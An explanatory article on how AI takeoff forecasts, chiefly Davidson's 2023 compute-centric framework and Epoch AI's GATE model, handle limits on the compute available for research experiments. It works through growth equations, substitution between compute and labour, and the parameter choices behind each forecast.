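# How AI takeoff models treat limits on compute for experiments

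## Takeoff models and the compute that experiments use

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and by 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was writing differential equations for the process (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Current takeoff models mostly take their equations from the economics of growth. Researchers use them to study how fast a takeoff would go and whether it would continue.

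The question has become less hypothetical since the first of these models appeared in 2023. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In March 2026, AI was completing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with only broad human supervision. By August, it was completing 26%.

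AI improves when developers use more hardware, and when they find better algorithms, data and training methods for the hardware they already have. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) compares several measurements and estimates that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months, so a job that needs 1,000 chips in January needs about 500 in July. This estimate leaves out some of the gains from tasks AI previously could not do at all, which are much harder to measure.

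A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software, with hardware held fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion and treat the software loop, in which AI designs better AI software, as the classic case. This loop gets most of the attention because it could run quickly. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, but has to wait for factories to produce new chips. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances in months or less, whereas Forethought's definition requires progress to keep accelerating. A burst of very fast progress that soon slowed down could therefore meet only the first definition.

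### Why the research needs experiments

Machine-learning researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new idea will work. To test a new training method, they have to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Most ideas fail, and some that help a small model don't help a large one. These experiments require computing hardware, usually called compute.

This is the basis of the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a follow-up note, explains the objection but mostly rejects it. Sceptics argue that AI researchers can get more out of each experiment only up to a point, after which additional AI researchers have to wait for the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress on fixed hardware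 eventually slows.

The reply is that with a great deal of thinking, researchers can learn more from a small amount of compute. Forethought lists some ways to do this: catching bugs before a run starts, picking the most promising ideas, stopping a run once the answer is clear, and testing on small models and extrapolating. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Work on prompts or on the software tools around a model hardly needs large experiments. Both sides accept that research uses compute and thought, but they disagree about how much thought it takes to replace a given amount of compute, and over how much progress this substitution can continue.

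### Three uses of compute

AI companies use compute to test research ideas, to train the final model they release, and to run trained models (inference compute). The trained models include those that serve customers and those that work as AI researchers inside the company. In a takeoff, AI researchers and their experiments therefore use the same stock of chips.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They used stock-market filings to make the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese companies, and found that final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures are shares of spending.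 Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Takeoff models need to know how much compute goes to experiments, but company accounts rarely report this separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion, spread over several years, for research. If final training runs cost only about half a billion dollars, most of the "training" spending must have paid for something else. More recent disclosures are no more detailed. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and an estimated share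 of less than a third to serving customers. It remains unclear how much of the research and development portion paid for experiments.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, guesses how the leading company would divide its compute during a takeoff. It puts 35% towards experiments, 20% towards synthetic data and 5–10% towards running the AI researchers. In this scenario, experiments get several times as much compute as the AI researchers who design them, even though AI labour is plentiful.

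Modelers also use "compute" without a qualifier to mean different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it to mean inference compute for automated researchers and leaves a full account of other uses of compute to later work. Readers who take the word to mean experiment compute will misread the result.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and its engineers then double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run 2,000, so effective compute has doubled. Software progress enlarges the AI workforce in this way, and every model of a software intelligence explosion relies on this effect.

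### The growth equation

Most of the models share one equation for software progress:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F^λ

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, F is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect, because researchers catch the easy ideas first. λ, which is at most 1, measures the loss from duplicated work, or stepping on toes. With λ = 0.5, four times the research effort gives only twice the progress.

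Ord traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995. It helps explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth requires more and more researchers.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, θ · A^(−β) · F^λ. Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^(−β), and each doubling of F multiplies it by 2^λ. With a fixed human workforce, F stays constant, so growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If research effort were only labour, F would rise in proportion too, and each doubling of A would multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress would then accelerate if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than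 1.

The ratio r is called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doubling needs:

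| Papers needed for each new doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many | 2 papers ÷ 1 AI = 2 months | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 months | 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 months | 0.63 |
| Twice as many | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 months | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 months | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 months | 1 |
| One and a half times as many | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 months | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 months | 4.5 ÷ 4 = 1.1 months | 1.7 |

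Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Some limit that the equation leaves out would prevent that, and the useful question is how far progress gets before then.

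Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In one Forethought example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3 and the same first doubling, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than 8 days. Nobody knows whether r for AI research is above or below 1. Forethought's best guess, after allowing for constant hardware, runs from about 0.5 to 2.

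Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but generally differs from it elsewhere. He also notes that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers and does not directly model smarter ones. He therefore regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. To include such gains, Forethought counts an increase in ability as one doubling if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would.

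### Putting compute and labour into one formula

The toy model's AI researchers write their papers without running anything. To bring experiments in, a modeler has to treat research effort F as the product of two inputs, experiment compute K and cognitive labour L. The usual choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If K and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, then K, L and F all equal 1 at the start. α is then the compute share, the percentage by which research effort rises when experiment compute rises by 1% and labour stays constant. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other.

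Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is 2 and researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about 2%. If σ is 0.5, it will raise it by only about 0.5%, because compute is a poor replacement for researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, while Forethought uses ρ. One well-known estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

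When ρ is below 0 (σ below 1) the inputs are complements, and when it is above 0 they are substitutes. At exactly ρ = 0 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^α · L^(1−α), in which more of either input always helps but helps less and less. The differences look minor until labour becomes very abundant. Holding experiment compute at today's level, with α = 0.5, the formula gives these multiples of today's research effort:

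| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

In the top two rows, research effort approaches a limit that more labour cannot raise. Whether AI research has such a limit is one of the main things modelers dispute. Cobb-Douglas has no limit, but a hundredfold increase in the workforce still raises research effort only tenfold.

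The choice of function also changes the threshold for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for each case, assuming fixed hardware and AI that fully replaces human researchers. If compute and labour are substitutes, research can eventually rely on labour alone, and r above 1 is enough. Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort grows only as A^(1−α), so r must exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if the compute share α is one half. If the inputs are complements, research effort levels off, and growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, with good reason, since it would allow a constant staff of human researchers to set off an explosion without AI.

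So the same r of 1.5 gives an explosion under one formula and a fizzle under another. A forecast that quotes r without the formula is incomplete.

### What a modeler has to decide

Modelers first have to decide how compute and labour combine. The CES function can express this choice, but they still need a value for its parameter ρ, which can come from data on AI companies, from other industries, or from researchers' judgment about what they could do with far more help and no more chips. Some modelers choose Cobb-Douglas outright, which is a strong assumption because it rules out in advance any ceiling on what more labour can achieve with fixed compute.

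A modeler must also say whether compute grows. The definition of a software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed to isolate what software could do alone, but actual hardware is growing quickly. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of AI compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If one company's experiment compute grew at that rate, its research effort under Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5 would rise about 1.6-fold a year even if it added no researchers, human or AI. The gain matters more if compute and researchers are complements, because additional compute then raises the ceiling on research effort.

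Then there is the size of a useful experiment, which is easy to miss because the CES function as written above hides it. K counts compute, but researchers learn from experiments, and the number of experiments that a given amount of compute buys depends on how big each one must be. If small models teach researchers what they need, better software makes each test cheaper, and the supply of experiments grows even on frozen hardware. The picture changes if only near-frontier experiments are informative, meaning tests whose size is a sizeable fraction of the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these as

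E = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x is the benefit from extrapolation. A company whose research compute equals its training compute can afford one full-size test, or a thousand if tests at a thousandth of the size are good enough. Software progress does not help here, because it makes the final run and the experiments more effective by the same factor and the ratio stays where it was. Hardware growth may not help either. Suppose a company triples its experiment compute while its largest training run grows tenfold. It can run three times as many experiments of the old size, and more than that once its software improves, but only 30% as many near-frontier ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on which of these cases applies mixed: tests at small scale may reveal little about what works at the frontier, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small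 models.

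## Experiment compute in the 2023 compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in June 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), forecasts AI takeoff by estimating how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The forecast weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they prioritised it. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

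This takeoff ends roughly where a software intelligence explosion would begin, and chips keep improving throughout. The model therefore has to cover investment, chip design and the wider economy as well as AI research. Experiment compute is a small part of the model, and Davidson developed it in much less detail than the rest.

Davidson started from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which used comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed to train human-level AI. Both forecasts assume that a big enough training run could have produced AGI, meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, even with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median guess for the size of that run is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24. Better algorithms reduce the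 physical compute needed. AI that could do only 20% of cognitive tasks would need a smaller run, by his best guess 10,000 times smaller. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap and thinks anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million is plausible.

### From investment to faster research

The effective compute in the largest training run is software efficiency multiplied by the compute each dollar buys and the number of dollars spent. The length of takeoff is roughly the gap in effective compute divided by how fast effective compute grows. Davidson simulates this growth in short time steps, repeating the same loop of calculations at each step.

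The loop starts with investors, who "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the fraction of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, while worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years. Human effort in software research grows by 25% a year, and the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year.

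Bigger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks. AI takes over a task when it can do the task and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it now. The second condition rarely causes a delay. On Davidson's central assumptions, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it had trained the first one.

In the model, AI does a growing share of hardware and software research. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of computing per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. New chip designs have to wait for factories, so the model tracks yearly chip production separately from the total stock. Better hardware and software allow a bigger training run, which automates more tasks, and let more copies of AI work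 on the tasks it already does. AI also raises world output, and some of the extra money buys more chips.

Davidson estimates that crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) at half an order a year takes 8 years with no help from AI. His full simulation includes some delays that this calculation ignores, and in it takeoff takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work. When AI does some of the work, takeoff falls to about 5 years.

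People still supply most of the extra research effort early on. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that AI adds more effort than growth in human staff does once AI performs about 25% of research tasks, or somewhat more after allowing for bottlenecks.

### Where experiments enter

The full text introduces software research with a formula that has no experiments in it:

I = L^(1−f) · C^f

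I is research input per year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. Research input is a Cobb-Douglas function of L and C whose exponents shift as automation proceeds, so it depends only on L when f is 0 and only on C when f is 1.

Hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace by thinking. Davidson adds them as capital, K:

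I = K^α · L^((1−α)(1−f)) · C^((1−α)f)

The compute-centric framework sets α at 0.3, based on figures for research and development in general, where labour accounts for between 65% and perhaps 90% of costs. In software research, K is the physical compute used for experiments. It performs a fixed fraction of the tasks, however good AI becomes.

K is physical compute, so doubling software efficiency doubles C but doesn't change K. Each software advance therefore makes thinking more plentiful relative to experiments. A modeler who believed that better software also lets experiments use less compute would replace K with effective compute, which would make the shortage of experiment compute milder. In Davidson's model, the world instead eases the shortage by buying more and better chips. In his median results, the amount of computing a dollar buys is doubling every 1.2 years two years before full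 automation, and every 0.3 years one year before it.

The simulation uses CES functions, which allow hard ceilings. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical page that accompanies the online tool, lists one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. He describes the evidence behind these ceilings as only weakly relevant. For software research, he warns in his summary that limited compute could become a bottleneck, but he gives no ceiling, compute share or ρ for experiments.

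The missing numbers matter a great deal. When ρ is below 0, the ceiling on research effort with fixed compute is α^(1/ρ) times today's level. A 30% share and a 100-fold ceiling, Davidson's figures for hardware research, correspond to a ρ of about −0.26. For software research, the same formula gives these ceilings:

| Compute share (α) | Ceiling if ρ = −0.25 | Ceiling if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 times today's effort | 100 times |
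| 0.3 | 123 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 4 times |

A ceiling of 10,000 would barely change forecasts of the first year after AGI, but one of 4 would stop a software intelligence explosion almost immediately.

The full text of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent about whether the simulation includes experiments. In the main text, he writes that physical compute performs a constant fraction of software tasks. But in one footnote he writes that the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments, and in another he assigns capital 30% of hardware tasks and 0% of software tasks. The document still contains drafting notes marked "TODO", so the footnotes may describe an earlier version of the model.

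Whether the compute share is 0% or 30% could decide whether software progress can sustain itself. Under Cobb-Douglas with fixed chips, it can only if r × (1 − α) is above 1, where α is the compute share, a condition that Whitfill and Wu derived. Davidson's summary puts r for software at 1.25, which is enough for an explosion if the compute share is zero. The break-even share is 20%, and at 30% the product is 0.88 and progress fizzles out. However, the 1.25 rests on a deliberately cautious assumption about how fast software for AGI improves, and in the full text Davidson reads the historical data as suggesting 2.5. With that value, the product is 1.75 even at a 30% share. In 2023 he thought a self-sustaining software loop was more likely than not.

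### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Research can also stall when compute is plentiful, because AI can do only some of the work. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human time. If AI only matches this increase on its own tasks, output doubles. If AI can do unlimited work on its tasks, output rises further until the human tasks limit it.

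The ceiling depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Davidson uses a CES function for this too, with a ρ of −0.5 (σ = 0.67), so that the tasks are complements. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the ceiling is 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ), which at his value of ρ is 1/(1−f)³:

| Tasks automated | AI only keeps pace with people | Unlimited AI labour on its tasks |
|---|---|---|
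| 20% | 1.25 times the output | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

For research, these are immediate gains in pace. They shrink later as ideas get harder to find.

The ceiling in the last column rises steeply with automation and disappears at 100%, when no human tasks remain. A ceiling from experiment compute does not rise as AI improves, and only more chips or experiments that use less compute can raise it. Before AGI, both ceilings can limit research at the same time. With Davidson's hardware figures, a 30% share for equipment and a ρ of −0.26, 75% automation increases cognitive work at most 64-fold, which raises research effort at most 11-fold if equipment is fixed. At full automation cognitive work has no limit, but research effort still cannot exceed 100 times its starting level.

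The two ceilings also matter at different times. Unautomated tasks slow research during most of the takeoff Davidson measures, when AI can do a fifth or a half of the work. A shortage of experiments becomes severe when thinking is extremely plentiful, which in his model happens around AGI and afterwards. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he works through a case in which developers train AGI with 10^32 FLOP and use a tenth of the training compute to run 100 million AGIs as researchers. Software efficiency first doubles in about a month. Assumptions ten times as aggressive shorten this to a couple of weeks, but Davidson notes that experiments would by then start to hold research back.

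### The forecast and what moves it

Epoch AI wrote the model's code, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can enter their own assumptions. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website. The main forecast comes from 10,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters. Davidson then used his judgment to adjust the results. He made very fast takeoffs more likely, because AI might improve in jumps, and lengthened the other takeoffs to allow for delays in deploying AI and gathering data.

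| Percentile | Simulation, all cognitive tasks | Simulation, AI research tasks | Davidson's own view, all tasks | Davidson's own view, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The columns for research tasks cover both hardware and software research. They show longer times mainly because research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would reach the 20% mark in research sooner. The simulation's median date for full automation is 2043. The technical description gives slightly different medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for the takeoff.

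The median takeoff is also shorter than the 5 years from Davidson's best-guess parameters. Some random draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy in 2023, and the modelers redrew them. This reduced the typical gap to about 2,000-fold, compared with 10,000-fold in the best guess. The simulations also allow research to be easier to automate than other work.

The modelers moved one parameter at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one, holding the others at their best guesses. The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* then ranks the parameters by how much this changes the takeoff length. The top seven, in order, were the compute needed to train AGI, the effective FLOP gap, the loss from running research in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, the drag from unautomated cognitive tasks,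 and the extent to which longer thinking can replace a bigger training run.

The top two parameters strongly affect the forecast. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. In his simple calculation without AI labour, cutting the gap from 10,000 to 100 shortens takeoff from about 8 years to 2 or 3.

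Experiment compute is not among the seven, and Davidson's summary gives no takeoff length for a high or low value of it. If the modelers did vary it, it affected the result less than any of the seven did. If the simulation left experiments out, as the footnote states, the absence of experiment compute from the list is not evidence that it matters little. Even a proper test of this kind might find a small effect, because the measured takeoff ends at full automation, just when a shortage of experiments would start to slow progress. Experiment compute could have little effect on the three-year takeoff and still determine what happened in the year after it.

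Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI. He listed costly experiments and the need to rerun months-long training among the factors that could slow software progress. He kept his estimate because he thought AI would raise the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold and physical compute would also be growing quickly. The second reason does not apply if hardware is assumed to be fixed.

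### Criticisms and later revisions

The most direct criticism of Davidson's treatment of experiments concerns the self-sustaining software loop he called a "software singularity". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the scenario depends on the assumption that cognitive labour alone drives software progress, while Epoch thinks experiments probably play a big role too. It also notes a bias in the other direction, since the scenario holds the stock of compute constant and a growing stock could speed up research. The criticism applies fully to the simple formula with r above 1, but less to the complete model, where compute grows and may have a share of its own.

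Other reviewers focused on other parts of the model. Trent Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates than Davidson's and posted them at Davidson's encouragement. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review, called the work close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. Its most serious objections were to the evidence for the effective FLOP gap, switching off the trade-off between training and thinking time by default, and the way the model multiplies hardware by software.

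The last of these also affects experiments. The reviewer cites a comparison of two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, in which the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the improvement would be about 150 times more valuable than a fixed multiplier implies. Software progress would then be faster than Davidson assumed. But researchers who tested such a method on a small model would see only a little of its benefit, which makes small experiments a poorer guide.

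The same reviewer argued that growth can approach a singularity only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson's model has no such delay for software. The argument extends to the time an experiment takes. If a useful training run lasts a month, and each run starts only after the results of the previous one are in, software cannot double every week.

The reviewer also objected to the sensitivity test, which varies one parameter while holding the rest at their best guesses. This can mislead if the parameter's effect depends on the others' values, so the reviewer asked for averages over many settings and for tests of parameters in pairs. Experiment compute is a good candidate for a paired test. Its share matters little if returns to research (r) are very high or very low, but under Cobb-Douglas with an r of 1.25, raising the share from 10% to 30% turns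 an explosion into a fizzle.

Davidson anticipated part of the objection in 2023, when his strongest case for a slow takeoff included the possibility that software progress depends on hardware progress. He replied more fully in the 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, arguing that thinking can replace compute more easily in AI research than labour can replace capital in other industries. In 2023, he had instead guessed at ceilings from general economic evidence.

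The forecast is now more than three years old, and some of its inputs are badly out of date. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI doubled every 2.5 years, and wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI 2 to 5 years closer and speed up takeoff. Forethought's 2025 estimate of the doubling time is about six months, and its range for r includes the 1.25 in Davidson's summary but not the 2.5 he first read from the data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also addresses a different question. It holds hardware fixed and models what happens after AI has automated AI research, a period the 2023 forecast covered only briefly.

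## Research compute and automation in Epoch's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI published in March 2025, calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, spending on AI grows at preset rates once investors recognize its economic potential. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) divide GATE into three modules. The first turns spending into computing power, the second turns computing power into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, some of which pays for more computing power.

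An imaginary planner decides each year how to split world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold and maximises the lifetime welfare of an average household, so it will cut consumption sharply now if automation will raise later consumption enough to make up for it.

GATE tracks compute in detail, but it sets none aside for experiments.

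### From spending to effective compute

Spending on chips adds to the world's stock of physical compute, Q:

dQ/dt = i · H − 0.3 · Q

H is the computing power that a dollar buys, i is yearly spending on chips after subtracting the extra costs of rapid expansion, and 0.3 is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The extra costs reflect a supply chain that takes years to enlarge. At the default settings, adding chips at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock costs ten times as much as it would without the extra costs. This increase is probably too steep. At the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth in AI compute capacity, GATE's formula would multiply the cost by roughly 15.

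Effective compute is Q · A, where A is software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware improves only new chips. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch, thinks this distinction is critical for modeling investment and had not seen it in earlier economic models.

Research raises both H and A. For software, the equation is

(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ · Λ

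This is the growth equation used by most takeoff models, with two changes. Yearly spending on software research, I, replaces research effort, F. A new term, Λ, slows growth by falling from 1 to 0 as software approaches a maximum efficiency, by default 10,000 times the 2025 level. It falls by the same amount for each tenfold improvement, so it reaches one half when software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025. Hardware research follows an equation of the same form.

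### What a research dollar buys

Erdil and colleagues use total spending so that they don't have to track human and AI labour in research separately. They don't track experiment compute separately either. The planner can use the compute stock only to train or run AI, so any experiments must be paid for from the research budget and run on chips that the model doesn't count. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, objected to this gap. Greenblatt thought research used more compute than either training or useful inference did.

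The starting budget covers researchers' salaries but not experiments. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates worldwide spending on software research at $5 billion a year by multiplying 50,000 researchers by a salary of $100,000. OpenAI alone spent about as much on research and development compute in 2024. Correcting the starting figure would not change the results much by itself, because the model adjusts θ to match the current speed of software progress. Doubling the starting budget would slow progress at any given later level of spending by only about 9%.

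Changing prices are a bigger problem, because a single budget can represent researchers and experiments together only while their prices stay fairly steady, and in a takeoff the price of thinking falls sharply. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on researchers and half on experiments, and AI then makes thinking a hundred times cheaper. If each idea needs fixed amounts of thought and compute, the same budget now buys about twice as much research. It would buy ten times as much under a Cobb-Douglas production function, and exactly as much as before in GATE. The model therefore cannot show whether experiments would become a bottleneck, because its research equation leaves out substitution between compute and thought. Epoch has argued elsewhere that experiments and researchers are complements, but GATE doesn't include this.

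AI labour affects AI research only through money. AI workers raise output, and the planner can spend some of the increase on research. A larger or more capable AI workforce does not make research cheaper. Erdil and colleagues reply that total spending becomes a better measure as AI replaces human researchers, and that users can change λ to suit their views. But λ stays constant throughout a simulation, so users cannot make research easier to scale up when AI researchers arrive.

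The default λ of 0.14 is also tied to human labour. It is the product of 0.4 and 0.35. The first number, which comes mainly from data on the chess program Stockfish, measures how much faster software improves when more people work on it. The second measures how much more labour extra money buys, allowing for rising wages. A company that could copy its AI researchers would not have to bid up wages to get more of them, so the second number should move towards 1 as AI takes over the work.

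### How fast software can improve

With λ at 0.14, doubling the speed of software progress takes about 141 times the spending, or $700 billion a year instead of $5 billion. Ideas also get harder to find, and the brake tightens as software approaches its maximum. Epoch's default settings imply the following:

| Software efficiency (2025 = 1) | Yearly growth if spending stays at $5 billion | Yearly spending needed to keep growth at 70% |
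|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $5 billion |
| 10 | 41% | $250 billion |
| 100 | 21% | $28 trillion |
| 1,000 | 8% | $25,000 trillion |

World output at the start of the simulation is $110 trillion. Keeping software progress at its initial speed would cost a quarter of this amount once efficiency had risen 100-fold, and more than 200 times this amount once it had risen 1,000-fold.

These amounts depend heavily on a few uncertain settings. If λ were 1, the top of Epoch's range, and the returns to research stayed the same, the $28 trillion would fall to $400 billion. Raising the maximum efficiency from 10,000 to a trillion, also the top of its range, would instead cut the $28 trillion to about $730 billion. The default maximum is based mostly on a guess that software can still improve by about as many orders of magnitude as it has since 2014. Epoch calls this number highly speculative in its documentation.

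The paper and the documentation also imply different returns to research (r). The documentation sets r at 1.25, which the table uses. The paper first calculates β as 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32, then lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 without recalculating β, so its listed defaults imply an r of only 0.44. With those defaults and constant spending, software that had become 100 times as efficient would be improving by 8% a year, compared with 21% if r were 1.25.

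Even an r of 1.25 does not produce a software intelligence explosion in GATE. The usual threshold of 1 applies when research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, but in GATE research effort rises only when spending does. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. They conclude that the kind of software explosion people usually describe is impossible in the model. This result follows from how they and their colleagues modeled research, so it is not evidence about whether such an explosion could happen in reality.

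The low λ does represent one real obstacle, the difficulty of dividing research among many workers. In a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that this difficulty could hold back progress even with millions of AI researchers, and that models of an intelligence explosion should include better ways of dividing the work.

### Automated tasks and the 0.61 elasticity

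The second module determines which tasks AI can do from the effective compute used in training so far, treated as one continuous run. Letting AI think for longer can have the same effect as up to a 300-fold increase in training compute. At the start, AI can do 10% of the world's work, and the largest training run has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Once the combined measure of training and thinking time passes about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, each further tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

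Running AI workers takes compute too. By default, replacing one person takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The planner must therefore choose between training AI that can do more tasks and running more AI workers on the tasks it can already do.

In the third module, AI workers are perfect substitutes for people on automated tasks, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. GATE combines the tasks with a CES function whose ρ is −0.65, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.61. If AI supplies unlimited labour on half the tasks and people move to the other half, total labour input can rise at most 5.8-fold. With the ρ of −0.5 that Davidson used, the limit is 8-fold. A Cobb-Douglas function then combines this labour with capital, which has a 35% share.

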